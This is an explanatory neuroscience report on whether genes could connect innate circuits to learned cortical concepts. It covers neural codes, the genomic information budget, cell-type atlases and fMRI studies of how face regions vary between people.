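# How concept representations in the cortex differ between people, and whether genes can wire an instinct to a learned concept

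## The question: can genes connect an instinct to a concept learned later?

Fear of snakes is one of the most commonly reported phobias, and words alone can set it off. A camper who hears "there's a snake in your tent" may freeze without seeing a snake. Two very different parts of the brain contribute to that reaction. The freezing and the racing heart come from an innate circuit, a group of neurons whose connections and effects depend mainly on genes. The trigger is a concept, a learned internal state that stands for a kind of thing, a person or an idea, and that is active when someone perceives the thing or merely thinks of it. The camper learned the concept "snake" in childhood, from picture books, zoos and conversation, after genes had laid out the circuit for freezing. The concept now somehow drives that circuit, and the question is whether genes could have made the connection in advance.

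Snakes are an easy case because a snake has a shape, and genes might build a detector for a shape. There is some evidence that they do. Hoehl, Hellmer and colleagues (2017), in *Itsy Bitsy Spider…*, showed photographs to six-month-old infants and measured their pupils, which widen with arousal. Spiders widened the pupils more than flowers of the same colour, brightness and size did (0.14 mm against 0.03 mm), though infants may simply find animals more arousing than plants. When the same 16 infants saw both snakes and fish, snakes widened their pupils no more than fish did. When one group of 16 saw only snakes and another 16 saw only fish, snakes had the larger effect (0.29 mm against 0.17 mm, p = 0.04). This evidence is weak, and arousal is not necessarily fear. *The Saliency of Snake Scales and Leopard Rosettes to Infants* reports no fear of snake-patterned jars at 7 to 15 months, and cites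 earlier work that found fear of a live snake from about age two. Even if the infants' response is real and innate, it is a response to a picture, so it doesn't explain the reaction of the camper, who had no picture to respond to.

Other concepts have no shape. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, gives an example in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (revised March 2025). An acquaintance, Rita, says something about politics that implies she thinks you are stupid. Byrnes argues that this hurts because of an innate drive to be liked and admired. But the sound of Rita's voice may not reveal the insult. To notice it, you have to know who Rita is, what her words mean and what they imply about people who vote as you do. Recognizing a rival or the prospect of your own death poses the same difficulty.

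Byrnes and others claim that genes cannot wire such a response directly. According to *Two subsystems* (revised January 2026), the cortex learns patterns in sensory input, then patterns among those patterns, and one of these may come to represent snakes. But a connection has to end on particular neurons, and the genome holds no information about which neurons will store that pattern. An older post, *Inner alignment in the brain*, describes the neurons that come to represent each pattern as an "essentially randomly-generated" set. On this view, genes still shape every concept indirectly, because they build the organ that learns them, but they cannot connect a particular learned concept to a particular instinct before birth.

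### Where the concepts and the instincts are

People depend on the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, to recognise objects, use language and plan. The hypothalamus, a small structure at the base of the brain, regulates hunger, body temperature and hormones. The brainstem joins the brain to the spinal cord and controls breathing, heart rate and many reflexes.

In *"Learning from scratch" in the brain* (revised January 2026), Byrnes estimates that more than 90 per cent of the brain's volume, including the cortex, starts out producing signals that help the animal no more often than chance would, and becomes useful only by learning, whereas the hypothalamus and brainstem work from birth. He presents this as a hypothesis, expects minor exceptions and is unsure how many neuroscientists share it. He adds that the cortex's learning rules and large-scale wiring are innate, so it is not a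 blank slate. If that wiring carries the same kind of input to the same patch of cortex in everyone, the location of a concept might be fairly predictable even though its content is learned.

Innate circuits can respond to visual input without waiting for the cortex. The superior colliculus, a visual centre in the brainstem, receives its own input from the eyes. In Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, Adam Marblestone, who heads the research organisation Convergent Research, describes it as a mostly innate system that picks out motion, faces and threats before the cortex has finished processing the scene. For mice, a dark blob expanding in the upper part of the visual field often means a diving bird. Byrnes describes a brainstem detector for such blobs that is wired directly to a circuit for running away, so the response requires no learned concept. A spoken warning about a snake,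 however, contains no visual pattern for the superior colliculus to detect.

### Sparse and distributed codes

Neurons signal by firing brief electrical pulses. A neuron is selective if it fires more for some things than for others, and selectivity is usually a matter of degree. In the primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes, many neurons respond best to edges at one orientation. But a neuron that prefers vertical edges still fires at half its maximum when the edge leans by somewhere between 27 and 45 degrees, according to measurements collected in *One Picture Is Worth at Least a Million Neurons* (Levy, Hasson and Malach, 2004). One neuron's firing rate is therefore not enough to determine an edge's orientation, which depends on the activity of many neurons together.

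The code for a concept is the pattern of neural firing that represents it. In a sparse code, few neurons fire for any one thing. The extreme case is the "grandmother cell", which fires only for one's grandmother. In a distributed code, many neurons fire for each thing, and each neuron fires for many things.

Levy and colleagues estimated that looking at one photograph of a face activates at least a million neurons in a face-selective region, about 2 per cent of the 50 million or so there. They started with the primary visual cortex, where they could work out from known anatomy and physiology roughly how many spikes per second a moving grating should produce in each cubic millimetre. They compared this figure with brain scans of people watching the grating to find how scanner signal relates to spikes. They then used that ratio to convert the face region's signal into spikes, and divided by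 the firing rate of a typical active neuron. For the visual cortex as a whole, they estimated between 30 and 300 million active neurons. These estimates rest on a chain of assumptions, each with a wide margin of error, and Levy and colleagues could not rule out that only the few most active neurons represent the face. But even if the count of active neurons is off by a large factor, it is still far more than one cell per face.

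A code of this kind has enormous capacity. If each concept has its own neuron, 1,000 neurons can represent 1,000 concepts. If each concept is a set of 20 active neurons, the same 1,000 neurons can form about 3 × 10^41 different sets. But one neuron's activity is then not enough to identify a concept. A neuron that fires for snakes also fires for many other things, and an instinct wired to that neuron alone would be triggered by all of them.

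### Place and code

Consider an innate circuit whose inputs from the cortex are set before the concept is learned and do not change afterwards. This is a fixed reader. In the simplest model it adds up the activity of the cortical neurons connected to it, each multiplied by the strength of its connection, and responds when the total passes a threshold:

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ > θ

Here x is the activity of a neuron, w is the strength of its connection to the reader (zero if there is none, negative if it inhibits) and θ is the threshold. Genes would have to fix every w before learning determines the values of x.

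Such a reader can detect snakes only if two conditions hold. The place condition is that the concept is represented in a predictable place, among neurons that connect to the reader. The code condition is that those neurons represent it in a predictable code, so that the connection strengths suit the pattern that learning produces. The code condition can fail even when the place condition is fully met.

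In a made-up example, Anna and Ben both store "snake" and "rope" in the same small region, which contains four groups of cells. In Anna, a snake activates groups one and three, and a rope activates groups two and four. In Ben, it is the other way round. The table gives illustrative numbers for the total that reaches each of two possible readings.

| Thought | Activity of the four groups | Reader with weights +1, +1, +1, +1 | Reader with weights +1, −1, +1, −1 |
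|---|---|---|---|
| Anna: snake | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Anna: rope | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 2 | −2 |
| Ben: snake | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 2 | −2 |
| Ben: rope | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 2 |

The reader with equal weights detects activity in the region in both Anna and Ben, but it doesn't distinguish a snake from a rope. The reader with mixed weights works well in Anna, but in Ben it responds to ropes instead of snakes.

Equal weights would be good enough if a whole region responded to only one category. Some patches of cortex, called category regions, come close to this because they respond more to one category, such as faces, than to others. A reader wired evenly to a face region might detect that someone is there, but it could not identify a particular person, such as a sister.

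On the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025, the machine-learning researcher Ilya Sutskever called it mysterious that evolution had given people such reliable social desires. He suggested that, because cortical regions sit in mostly the same spots from person to person, evolution might have hard-coded a location, like GPS coordinates, and made people care about whatever is active there. He then rejected the idea, arguing that children who lose half of their brain still develop all the usual regions in the remaining half. Even if that objection fails, the proposal addresses only the place condition. Coordinates would lead the reader to Anna's region and to Ben's, but the reader would still need to handle the differences in code shown in the table above.

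Both conditions can be met to varying degrees. A connection can evolve without working in everybody, as long as it helps often enough to outweigh its disadvantages. So how much brains differ, and at what scale, matters more than the fact that they differ.

### Three scales, and the instruments for each

People can differ in where a region lies, in the fine pattern of activity within it, or in what single cells respond to. Differences in location affect the place condition. Differences in fine patterns and single cells mostly affect the code condition, although they would also affect the place condition, on a microscopic scale, if the reader needed one specific cell.

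Researchers usually study regions and fine patterns with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects the response of blood vessels to neural activity rather than the spikes themselves. Active neurons do produce magnetic fields, but these are too weak for MRI to localise, according to *Uses, misuses, new uses and fundamental limitations of magnetic resonance imaging*. The blood vessel response is slow, peaking four to five seconds after the neural activity does, according to *Magnetic Resonance Imaging to Visualize Stroke and Characterize Stroke Recovery*. It is also spatially coarse. The unit of a scan is the voxel, a small cube of tissue usually 2 to 3 mm wide. At the 60,000 neurons per cubic millimetre that Levy and colleagues give for the primary visual cortex, a voxel holds between about half a million and 1.6 million neurons.

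The neurophysiologist Nikos Logothetis lists problems with fMRI that a better scanner would not fix. In *What We Can and What We Can't Do with fMRI* (2012), he describes recordings from monkeys in which the blood response stayed strong even though the neurons had stopped spiking. The signal reflects a region's input and internal processing more closely than its output. Excitation and inhibition can also look alike in the signal. Sparse codes are affected most, because slow, widespread changes, such as those that come with attention or motivation, can hide the activity of a handful of neurons.

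This makes fMRI better at showing that two people's neural codes differ than that they match. If their fine patterns differ from voxel to voxel, their neurons very probably respond differently too, allowing for differences in blood vessels and in how well the two brains are aligned. But if the patterns match, the individual neurons among the million in each voxel may still respond quite differently. Researchers also tend to blur their scans before analysis, which hides fine detail that a code might depend on. *Functional Imaging of Autonomic Regulation* notes that the filter is typically 8 mm wide. Many of the innate circuits are in the brainstem, and the same review notes that fMRI cannot easily separate some of the nuclei, or clusters of neurons, there.

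Electrodes, by contrast, can record single neurons, but they sample only a tiny fraction of them, and in people they go only where doctors have a medical reason to put them. A fine wire next to a neuron picks up its individual spikes. It also picks up the pooled spiking of cells within 0.1 to 0.3 mm, which is between 250 and 7,000 neurons at the density above, and slower voltage changes from as far as 3 mm away. If 2 per cent of neurons respond to a given face, a recording from 100 cells should catch about two of them. If one neuron in a million responds, the recording will almost certainly miss it without anyone knowing. Comparing people is harder still, because we can match a cortical neuron in Anna to one in Ben only by type and rough position.

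### Fixed and fitted readers

So far the connections have stayed fixed while the cortex learned, but they can change too. A fitted reader is a circuit that learns by adjusting its connections from the cortex. It uses a teaching signal, often from an innate detector, that indicates when it should have responded. The reader strengthens its connections from neurons that were active at those moments and weakens those that made it respond wrongly. In the example of the ropes and snakes, Anna's reader would move towards the weights +1, −1, +1, −1 and Ben's towards the reverse, so genes would not have to encode either set.

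Byrnes illustrates this with goslings, which follow the first suitable object they see during a few hours soon after hatching. He suggests that a crude innate detector in the gosling's brainstem registers something mother-like and sends a teaching signal, which trains a learning circuit on whatever the gosling is seeing. After those hours, the circuit permanently stops learning. Byrnes offers this as a plausible sketch and says he has not read the imprinting literature deeply.

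In *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, a conversation with Patel, Marblestone describes a version closer to the camper. People may flinch innately when something small and dark skitters towards them. Suppose a group of neurons learns to predict the flinch, and its inputs include the cortical neurons active for the word "spider". The group can then come to respond to the word alone. This explanation rests on Byrnes's theory, which Marblestone calls "far from validated in its details" in Asterisk.

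A fitted reader avoids most of the problems of a fixed one, because the concept can be anywhere among its inputs, in any code it can learn, and both can differ from person to person. Evidence that concepts vary between brains is therefore evidence against fixed readers but hardly against fitted ones. However, a fitted reader needs a teaching signal that indicates when a response was due and doesn't itself depend on the concept. Byrnes insists that an appeal to "learning" explains nothing until someone says where that signal comes from. For a snake on the path, a crude detector of shape and movement might provide it. It is much less obvious what could provide it for Rita's insult, or for death. The reader is also only as discerning as its teaching signal allows, so a gosling that hatches without its mother nearby may end up following a boot.

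## What genes can specify, and what a fixed connection would require

A fixed reader doesn't learn, so genes would have to specify all of its connections. Genes can produce elaborate behaviour without any teaching. *Complex computation from developmental priors* gives the example of turtles, which head for the sea as soon as they hatch. Closely related species of deer mouse dig very different burrows, and in *A critique of pure learning*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019) cites experiments in which pups raised by foster mothers of another species still dug burrows like those of their biological parents. But a circuit for digging connects muscles and touch sensors that are in the same place in every mouse, whereas a circuit for fearing the concept "snake" would have to connect to a representation that doesn't exist until the concept is learned. Whether genes can do that depends on how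 they make connections.

### How genes wire a brain

Almost every neuron carries the same genome but uses only some of its genes. Proteins called transcription factors switch genes on and off, which determines the type of neuron a cell becomes, including which chemicals it releases, where its axon (output fibre) grows, and which molecules sit on its surface. Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues (2023), in *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types*, sorted about four million cells from mouse brains into 338 broad groups. They could assign a cell to the right group 94 per cent of the time using only the activity of 534 transcription factor genes.

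Cells also differ by position. Some molecules form gradients across a tissue, with more at one end than the other, and a cell can respond to the local concentration. *Constructive connectomics* proposes that many of these gradients come from the cells' family tree. Closely related cells tend to stay near each other and use similar genes, which creates overlapping gradients that a growing axon can follow.

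Guidance molecules attract or repel the tip of an axon as it grows. The best-understood case is the route from the eye to the superior colliculus in the brainstem. Axons from the side of the retina nearest the temple carry many copies of a receptor called EphA. The proteins that bind to it, the ephrin-As, repel axons that carry the receptor and are more concentrated towards the back of the colliculus. Axons from the temple side therefore stop near the front, while axons from the nose side, which have fewer receptors, grow further back. Two opposing gradients can thus arrange tens of thousands of axons into a map of the retina without separate genes to specify each axon's target.

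Once an axon has arrived, it has to connect to the right cells. Adhesion molecules on cell surfaces help matching types to connect. Yao and colleagues could identify a mouse cell's broad group 88 per cent of the time from 857 genes for such molecules, so there is enough variety for cells to recognise each other by type. Many mammalian neurons also carry something like an individual label. Each switches on its own random selection from about 60 adhesion proteins, the clustered protocadherins, which helps it to tell its own branches from a neighbour's. But because the selection is random, the label can't serve as an address. A label that marks a particular neuron in Anna may mark a different one in Ben, or none.

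Spontaneous activity then sharpens the map. Before the eyes can see, waves of firing sweep across the retina, so that neighbouring cells fire together and distant ones do not. Connections from cells that fire together grow stronger while the others weaken, so each spot in the colliculus ends up with input from a smaller patch of retina. In mice with a mutation that disrupts the waves, the map still forms but is blurrier. The process resembles learning, but the training data come from the animal's own retina and are much the same in every individual. The waves carry information about which cells are neighbours, and perhaps about how images move, but none about what a snake looks like.

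### More types in the brainstem than in the cortex

If genes wire the brain by cell type and position, the number of cell types limits how finely they can wire it. Brain atlases now give rough counts of these types. To build an atlas, researchers measure which genes are active in each of millions of cells, and a computer groups cells with similar gene activity into clusters, which serve as cell types.

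In the mouse, Yao and colleagues found 5,322 clusters. The excitatory neurons of the cortex, defined broadly to include the hippocampus and olfactory areas, made up 517 of them. The hypothalamus and the neighbouring extended amygdala had 1,404. The midbrain and hindbrain had 1,431 clusters of excitatory and related neurons, and 1,040 inhibitory clusters that include those of the cerebellum. The figure for the cortex leaves out its inhibitory neurons, which belong to a separate group of 1,051 clusters along with those of several deeper structures. But even with that whole group included, the cortex would have 1,568 clusters against nearly 3,900 for the other regions, although it has 4 to 15 times the volume of any other major brain structure.

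Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues (2023), in *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain*, reached a similar result by a different method. They counted how many cell types account for 95 per cent of the mapped locations in each small structure. The midbrain was the most diverse region, followed by the hypothalamus and then the pons and medulla, which are the lower parts of the brainstem. About three genes together were typically enough to distinguish one type from all the others.

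The human data support the same conclusion. Axios' *New brain map reveals thousands of cell types* (2023) reports more than 3,300 types across the human brain, with many more types of neuron in the brainstem and hypothalamus than in the cerebral cortex. The exact numbers are not very reliable, because they depend on how finely the computer divides the cells. For the human hypothalamus alone, *A comprehensive spatio-cellular map of the human hypothalamus* (Tadross, Steuernagel and colleagues, 2025) reports 452 clusters, including cells other than neurons, whereas *Single-cell genomics reveals region-specific developmental trajectories underlying neuronal diversity* (2023) reports 108 types of neuron.

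However, Yao and colleagues found more types in a single cortical area than in many single nuclei of the hypothalamus or brainstem. The lower brain is more diverse overall because it has many small nuclei with their own types, while the cortex repeats much the same set of types across a large sheet. For wiring, that repetition matters more than the total number of types. A gene active in only a few types of hypothalamic neuron gives an axon a specific target. The peptide AgRP, for instance, marks a small population that drives eating. A gene that marks a type of cortical neuron usually marks it across a wide area, regardless of what the neurons there will later learn.

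The cortex's excitatory neurons change gradually from one area to the next, and the primary visual cortex has a few types of its own. But within an area, many neurons share each type. The Allen Institute's *whole human brain taxonomy* lists 69 types of neuron in one part of the human temporal lobe, 24 excitatory and 45 inhibitory. Suppose the face region for which Levy and colleagues estimated 50 million neurons has a similar number of types. Each type would then have about 720,000 members on average, and there would be no obvious way for genes to distinguish between members that lie close together. Newborns may have even fewer types. According to The Scientist's *A New Cell Atlas Helps Researchers Navigate the Developing Brain*, new types of neuron keep appearing in the mouse visual cortex after birth.

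### The information budget

A second limit is the size of the genome, though it hardly constrains the roundworm *C. elegans*. The worm has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another, and its wiring is largely the same in every individual of an inbred strain. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, calculate that a complete table of which neuron connects to which would need about 90,000 bits, and that the worm's genome can hold about 200 million.

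The human genome, by contrast, is far too small to list a target for every synapse in the brain. Each of its 3.1 billion base pairs is one of four kinds and can carry 2 bits, so the genome can hold at most about 6.2 billion bits. Identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes about 36 bits, so listing a target for each of 10^14 synapses would take about 3.6 × 10^15 bits, some 580,000 times the genome's capacity. Zador, using rounder numbers, calls the shortfall "at least six orders of magnitude", which is slightly more than his own figures give. Shuvaev and colleagues, who count only the cortex, put it at five to six orders of magnitude. The true gap must be larger, since the genome also has to build the rest of the body.

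Zador concludes that the genome must encode rules for wiring rather than a list of connections, and he calls this constraint the genomic bottleneck. A rule as short as "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can specify a grid of any size. Shuvaev and colleagues used artificial neural networks to test whether short rules can also produce circuits that do something specific and useful. They used one small network as a "genome" to generate the connection strengths of a much larger one. Each neuron in the larger network had a unique label, a string of ones and zeros. The small network took the labels of two neurons and returned the strength of the connection between them.

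The researchers alternated between training the large network on a task and training the small one to reproduce the resulting weights. In a test on handwritten digits, a "genome" of about 2,000 numbers generated a network of about 600,000 connections that identified 94 per cent of digits correctly before any training of its own, compared with about 98 per cent for a fully trained network. With more than a thousandfold compression, accuracy was still 79 per cent. On colour photographs of ten kinds of things, such as cats and aeroplanes, accuracy with 92-fold compression was 76 per cent before training, compared with 89 per cent after full training.

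This is good evidence that a small genome can, in principle, specify a detector for something as particular as a handwritten 7. It is weaker evidence for a fixed reader for "snake", because the test has two features that the cortex probably lacks. First, each neuron has a unique label, so the rules can treat any neuron differently from any other. Second, the inputs have a fixed meaning. Each of the network's 784 inputs is the same pixel in every copy, so weights that work in one copy work in all of them. When the researchers shuffled the generated weights among the connections, accuracy fell to 10 per cent, the same as guessing. The superior colliculus resembles the digit network in having inputs with a fixed meaning, because a given spot in it receives input from roughly the same part of the retina in every animal. A fixed reader of learned concepts would be closer to the shuffled version,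 because its weights would not match what its inputs mean.

Innate skills do not require unique labels. *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (2025) describes work by Stöckl, Lang and Maass, who used simulated evolution to adjust only the probability that a neuron of one type connects to a nearby neuron of another. The resulting networks could innately perform basic computations and control movement. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) extends the compression approach to recurrent networks, whose neurons feed back on each other, and finds that a tight bottleneck need not harm performance. In *Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks* (2026), a compact set of growth rules gave networks an 8.4-fold advantage in competence over randomly wired ones. A learning rule then adapted the networks further,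 but the layout from the growth rules mattered more. The comparison with random networks rests on only 65 competent ones, whose connection strengths also followed a different distribution.

None of this work requires a genome to connect one circuit to something that another circuit will learn later. The results suggest that genes can specify far more than one might expect from the size of the genome, provided they also control what the inputs mean.

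### One pointer is affordable

The genome is too small to hold a full wiring list, but a fixed reader needs only a list of its own inputs. The address of one neuron would take 36 bits, or 18 base pairs, so a reader with 1,000 chosen inputs would need 18,000 base pairs. That is about 0.0006 per cent of the genome, and many genes are longer. The genome's size therefore doesn't prevent genes from wiring an instinct to a concept.

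No known mechanism turns a string of 18 base pairs into directions to one particular cell. Axons follow gradients and recognise cell types, as described above. Even if an axon from the circuit for freezing could reach exactly the same cortical neuron in Anna and in Ben, the connection would be useless unless that neuron came to represent snakes in both of them, and there is no dependable link between a neuron's address and the concept it comes to represent.

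The hippocampus, a structure beneath the cortex that is important for memory, is an example of an innate system that doesn't fix that link in advance. Many of its neurons are place cells, which fire when an animal is in a particular spot. Zador notes that a map made of these cells appears when rat pups first explore outside the nest, so the tendency to form one is innate. But the cells form new place fields, the areas where they fire, whenever the animal enters a new environment. Genes therefore provide cells that will represent places, but don't determine which cell represents the nest and which represents the food.

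### Why a fixed reader cannot favour one concept

The following argument is this report's own derivation rather than a published result. It applies to exchangeable cells, which are cells that genes do not distinguish, so before learning each is equally likely to come to represent a given concept.

Suppose that a reader takes input from N exchangeable cells, with connection strengths w₁ to w_N that genes set before learning. Let xᵢ(c) be the activity that cell i will show for concept c once the person has learned it. As before, the reader adds up its weighted inputs:

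R(c) = w₁x₁(c) + w₂x₂(c) + … + w_N x_N(c)

Nobody can know in advance which cells will be active for c. But because the cells are exchangeable, the expected activity is the same for all of them. Call it m(c). It equals the share of cells that the concept activates multiplied by how strongly each of those cells fires. The expected response of the reader is then

E[R(c)] = m(c) × (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_N)

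The expected response depends on the weights only through their sum. If the concepts "snake" and "rope" each activate the same share of cells at the same rate, they have the same m, so the reader has the same expected response to both. No choice of weights, positive or negative, changes this.

The made-up example of Anna and Ben shows the same thing on a small scale. The reader with mixed weights scored 2 for a snake in Anna and −2 in Ben, and −2 for a rope in Anna and 2 in Ben, so its average score was zero for both objects.

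A more complicated circuit would do no better, even one that responds to combinations of inputs instead of adding them up. If genes cannot distinguish the cells, then before learning, any pattern of activity is equally likely to end up representing "snake" or "rope", so the circuit will produce any given response equally often for both. The circuit can still detect how many cells are active and how strongly, which may be enough to register that something intense is happening but not to identify it.

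If a reader samples 1,000 cells in a region where each concept activates 1 cell in 200, an average of 5 of its inputs will be active for any concept, including the target. By chance, some concepts will activate more inputs than that in any one brain. If the reader responds only when at least 10 inputs are active, it will respond to the target in about 3 per cent of people. In each person, it will also respond to about 3 per cent of all other concepts, or 300 out of every 10,000. Each person would therefore freeze at a different, arbitrary set of things. Natural selection could not improve on this by favouring better weights, because weights that happened to suit a parent would be no more likely than any others to suit the child. A larger sample would not help either, because with 100,000 cells every concept would activate close to 500 inputs, and the differences between concepts would be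 proportionally smaller.

The derivation assumes that the reader's connections do not affect learning. If the reader's signals influenced which cells came to represent snakes, the cells connected to the reader would no longer be interchangeable with the rest. The derivation also does not apply to fitted readers.

### What breaks the symmetry

The assumption that cortical neurons are exchangeable is known to fail in some ways. The units of an artificial network are interchangeable in much the same sense before training, but cortical neurons already differ in type, position and connections.

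Cell type helps genes target a concept only if different concepts activate different mixes of cell types. There is little reason to expect that of snakes and ropes. If both activate a similar mix of the types in an area, a circuit that receives input from only one type still gets signals for both.

A neuron's position in a map is more promising. A neuron that receives input from the upper part of the visual field is more likely than others to end up representing things that appear overhead. If a molecular gradient and visual input together cause faces to be represented in the same patch of cortex in everyone, then genes could direct a connection to that patch without specifying anything about faces.

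Input and output connections can have a similar effect. A cell with input from the ears is a better candidate to represent a spoken word than one without, and a cell with input from an innate detector of slithering movement would be a better candidate to represent "snake". Genes do fix the connections that carry signals about some smells to innate circuits. On the output side, only some types of cortical neuron send axons as far as the brainstem, so a circuit there can receive direct cortical input only from those types.

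The connection could easily be worth having even if the bias were not large. To continue the illustration, suppose that genes direct the reader to a place where the target concept activates 1 cell in 50 and unrelated concepts still activate 1 in 200. The reader would then have about 20 active inputs for the target and 5 for the others. A threshold of 12 would detect the target in about 98 per cent of people and let through about one unrelated concept in 200.

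But the derivation still applies to concepts that share the advantage, such as a sister's face and a stranger's face in a region that favours faces in general. A fixed reader can therefore be only as specific as the differences between cells that exist before learning and reliably affect what each cell comes to represent. For a reader of faces, the most likely such difference is position. The cells that come to represent faces would have to be in similar enough positions in different people for the same genetic directions to work.

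## How far face, place, word and language regions differ between people

In nearly every adult, part of the fusiform gyrus, a ridge on the underside of the brain, responds more to faces than to other things. This part, called the fusiform face area, is in roughly the same place in most people, but its exact position varies by about a centimetre. Regions that respond most to bodies or written words lie close by, so a connection that grew to the same position in two people could reach the face area in one and a different region in the other.

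### How researchers map a region

To find a face region, researchers scan a person looking at blocks of pictures, some of faces and some of other things. For each voxel, they subtract the response to the other pictures from the response to faces, and call the difference a contrast. They divide the contrast by its margin of error to get a score, then keep only the voxels whose score passes a threshold. A clump of these voxels in roughly the expected place counts as the face region.

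A lenient threshold gives large regions that may merge with their neighbours, and a strict one gives small regions or none. Even with the same threshold for everyone, a person who fidgets in the scanner may seem to have a smaller region than one who lies still, because movement adds noise. Some of the differences between people therefore come from the measurement.

Researchers also need a way to match points in Anna's brain to points in Ben's. Volume alignment stretches and squeezes each three-dimensional scan until it matches a standard brain. It can match one wall of a fold to the opposite wall, which nearly touches it but is far away along the cortex. Surface alignment treats the cortex as a sheet, inflates it into a sphere and shifts points until different people's folds line up. *The impact of traditional neuroimaging methods on the spatial localization* (2018) reports that the most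 common version of the traditional volume-based approach locates cortical areas only 35 per cent as well as the best surface-based method.

After aligning the brains, researchers can build a probability map. For each voxel v, they calculate

p(v) = (number of people whose region includes v) / (number of people)

If everyone's region were identical, p would be 1 inside it and 0 outside. In real maps, p is highest near the middle and falls outwards. The highest value matters most for a reader that contacts a single spot, because it is the share of people whose region includes the best possible spot.

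### Face regions in 202 people

In *Quantifying interindividual variability and asymmetry of face-selective regions* (2015), Zhen, Yang and colleagues scanned 202 students in Beijing for about ten minutes each while they watched short film clips of faces, objects, scenes and scrambled objects. They blurred the scans with a 6 mm filter, aligned them by volume and kept voxels that responded more to faces than to objects at a lenient threshold (p = 0.01). Software divided each person's map into small parcels. Seven raters then assembled the parcels into six face regions per hemisphere, guided by anatomical landmarks and an earlier map of where face regions usually lie. Three of the six lie along the superior temporal sulcus (STS), a long groove on the side of the brain.

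| Region | Found in (right / left) | Best voxel inside the region in (right / left) | Mean volume in cm³ (right / left) | SD of the peak's position on the right, in mm (left–right, front–back, up–down) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occipital face area | 94% / 84% | 52% / 32% | 4.9 / 3.2 | 6, 7, 5 |
| Posterior fusiform face area | 98% / 93% | 64% / 44% | 3.7 / 2.4 | 4, 6, 5 |
| Anterior fusiform face area | 56% / 53% | 27% / 24% | 1.9 / 1.2 | 3, 7, 6 |
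| Posterior continuation of the STS | 84% / 69% | 35% / 27% | 4.1 / 2.4 | 7, 5, 7 |
| Posterior STS | 99.5% / 95% | 74% / 43% | 8.4 / 5.5 | 7, 6, 6 |
| Anterior STS | 95% / 87% | 47% / 33% | 4.9 / 3.8 | 6, 12, 8 |

The raters found the right posterior fusiform face area in 98 per cent of people, but no single voxel lay inside it in more than 64 per cent of them. On the left, the maximum was 44 per cent. These overlap percentages include people with no detectable region, which lowers them most for the anterior fusiform area. On the right, the voxel most often inside that area was inside it in 27 per cent of all people, but in nearly half of those who had the region.

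The region's size helps to explain why even the best voxel falls outside it in so many people. In the right posterior fusiform area, a typical person's peak (the voxel with the strongest preference for faces) is about 9 mm from the average position, based on the three standard deviations combined. A sphere with the region's average volume has a radius of just under 10 mm. The region is therefore typically displaced by about half its width, so a fixed point near the average position falls outside it in many people.

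A face region's size varies even more than its position. Across the six regions, the standard deviation of volume was between 67 and 90 per cent of the mean, whereas Zhen and colleagues cite about 10 per cent for the whole neocortex. The strength of the preference for faces varied much less, by about 20 per cent. If the volume differences are real, they create a problem for a fixed reader that adds up activity across a region. The same face would produce a much larger total in some people than in others, but genes would have set similar thresholds in all of them.

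Disagreement between raters explains little of this variation. Two raters outlined each region, and for most regions their outlines overlapped well, with a Dice coefficient above 0.7. This coefficient is twice the volume that two outlines share, divided by the sum of their volumes, so 1 means perfect overlap and 0 means none. Noise in the scans is a bigger concern. Rosenke, van Hoof and colleagues (2020), in *A Probabilistic Functional Atlas of Human Occipito-Temporal Visual Cortex*, mapped face, body, place and word regions in 19 adults and compared separate scanning runs from the same person. At a lenient threshold, the runs overlapped by only 0.4 to 0.77, depending on the category. When they predicted a new person's regions from everyone else's, using surface alignment, the best overlap ranged from 0.1 to 0.6. The comparison is imperfect, because a single run contains less data than the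 three runs used to map each person's regions. Still, with this much difference between runs from the same person, maps like Zhen's probably overstate how much brains differ.

### One face region, two, or seven?

Zhen and colleagues treated the posterior and middle parts of the fusiform gyrus as one region, because most people showed a single cluster of active voxels there. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Functionally and structurally distinct fusiform face area(s) in over 1000 participants*, argue that there are normally two regions. They outlined the face regions by hand in each hemisphere of 1,053 adults from the Human Connectome Project, a brain-imaging study. Every hemisphere had at least one region, and 95.44 per cent had two. The two regions were separated by an average gap of 6 mm in 68.76 per cent of hemispheres and touched in 26.69 per cent. Their peaks were 2.27 cm apart on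 average, measured along the cortex.

Smoothing explains part of the disagreement with Zhen's team. Chen and colleagues did not blur their scans, whereas a 6 mm filter tends to fill in a 6 mm gap between patches. Merging the patches may also have inflated Zhen's figures for how much position varies between people. If the posterior patch is stronger in one person and the middle patch is stronger in another, the combined region peaks in a different place in each person, even if the patches themselves are in the same places.

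Another research group, which scanned 25 adults in Canada and the Netherlands, argues that face regions do not correspond one to one between people. Participants saw six photographs a second, with a burst of faces every nine seconds, and the researchers looked for voxels whose activity rose and fell on that nine-second cycle. They used unsmoothed data and a strict threshold. They counted one to seven separate face clusters per person, with an average of 3.4, across the underside of the right occipital and temporal lobes. In 24 of the 25 people, they could not pick out exactly one posterior and one middle region in the right fusiform gyrus. The number of clusters still varied when they selected the same volume of each person's most face-selective tissue.

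The two groups counted differently. Chen's team expected two regions and used the folds of the cortex to separate them, even where face activity formed one continuous strip. In about a quarter of hemispheres, the count of two therefore depends on that rule. The other group used software to count every clump of at least three connected voxels. This method doesn't assume a number in advance, but it treats any break in the activity as a border, and the number of breaks depends on the threshold.

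Conventions like these are common, and they can make people look more alike than they are. When a person had several face clusters on the fusiform gyrus, *Explicating the Face Perception Network with White Matter Connectivity* gave the label "fusiform face area" to the middle cluster closest to the usual coordinates. *Neurodiversity in the brain*, a study of autism, first drew zones where many participants showed face activity, then took the most active 10 per cent of each person's voxels within each zone. This is a sensible way to compare responses, but by design it finds a region in every zone for every person.

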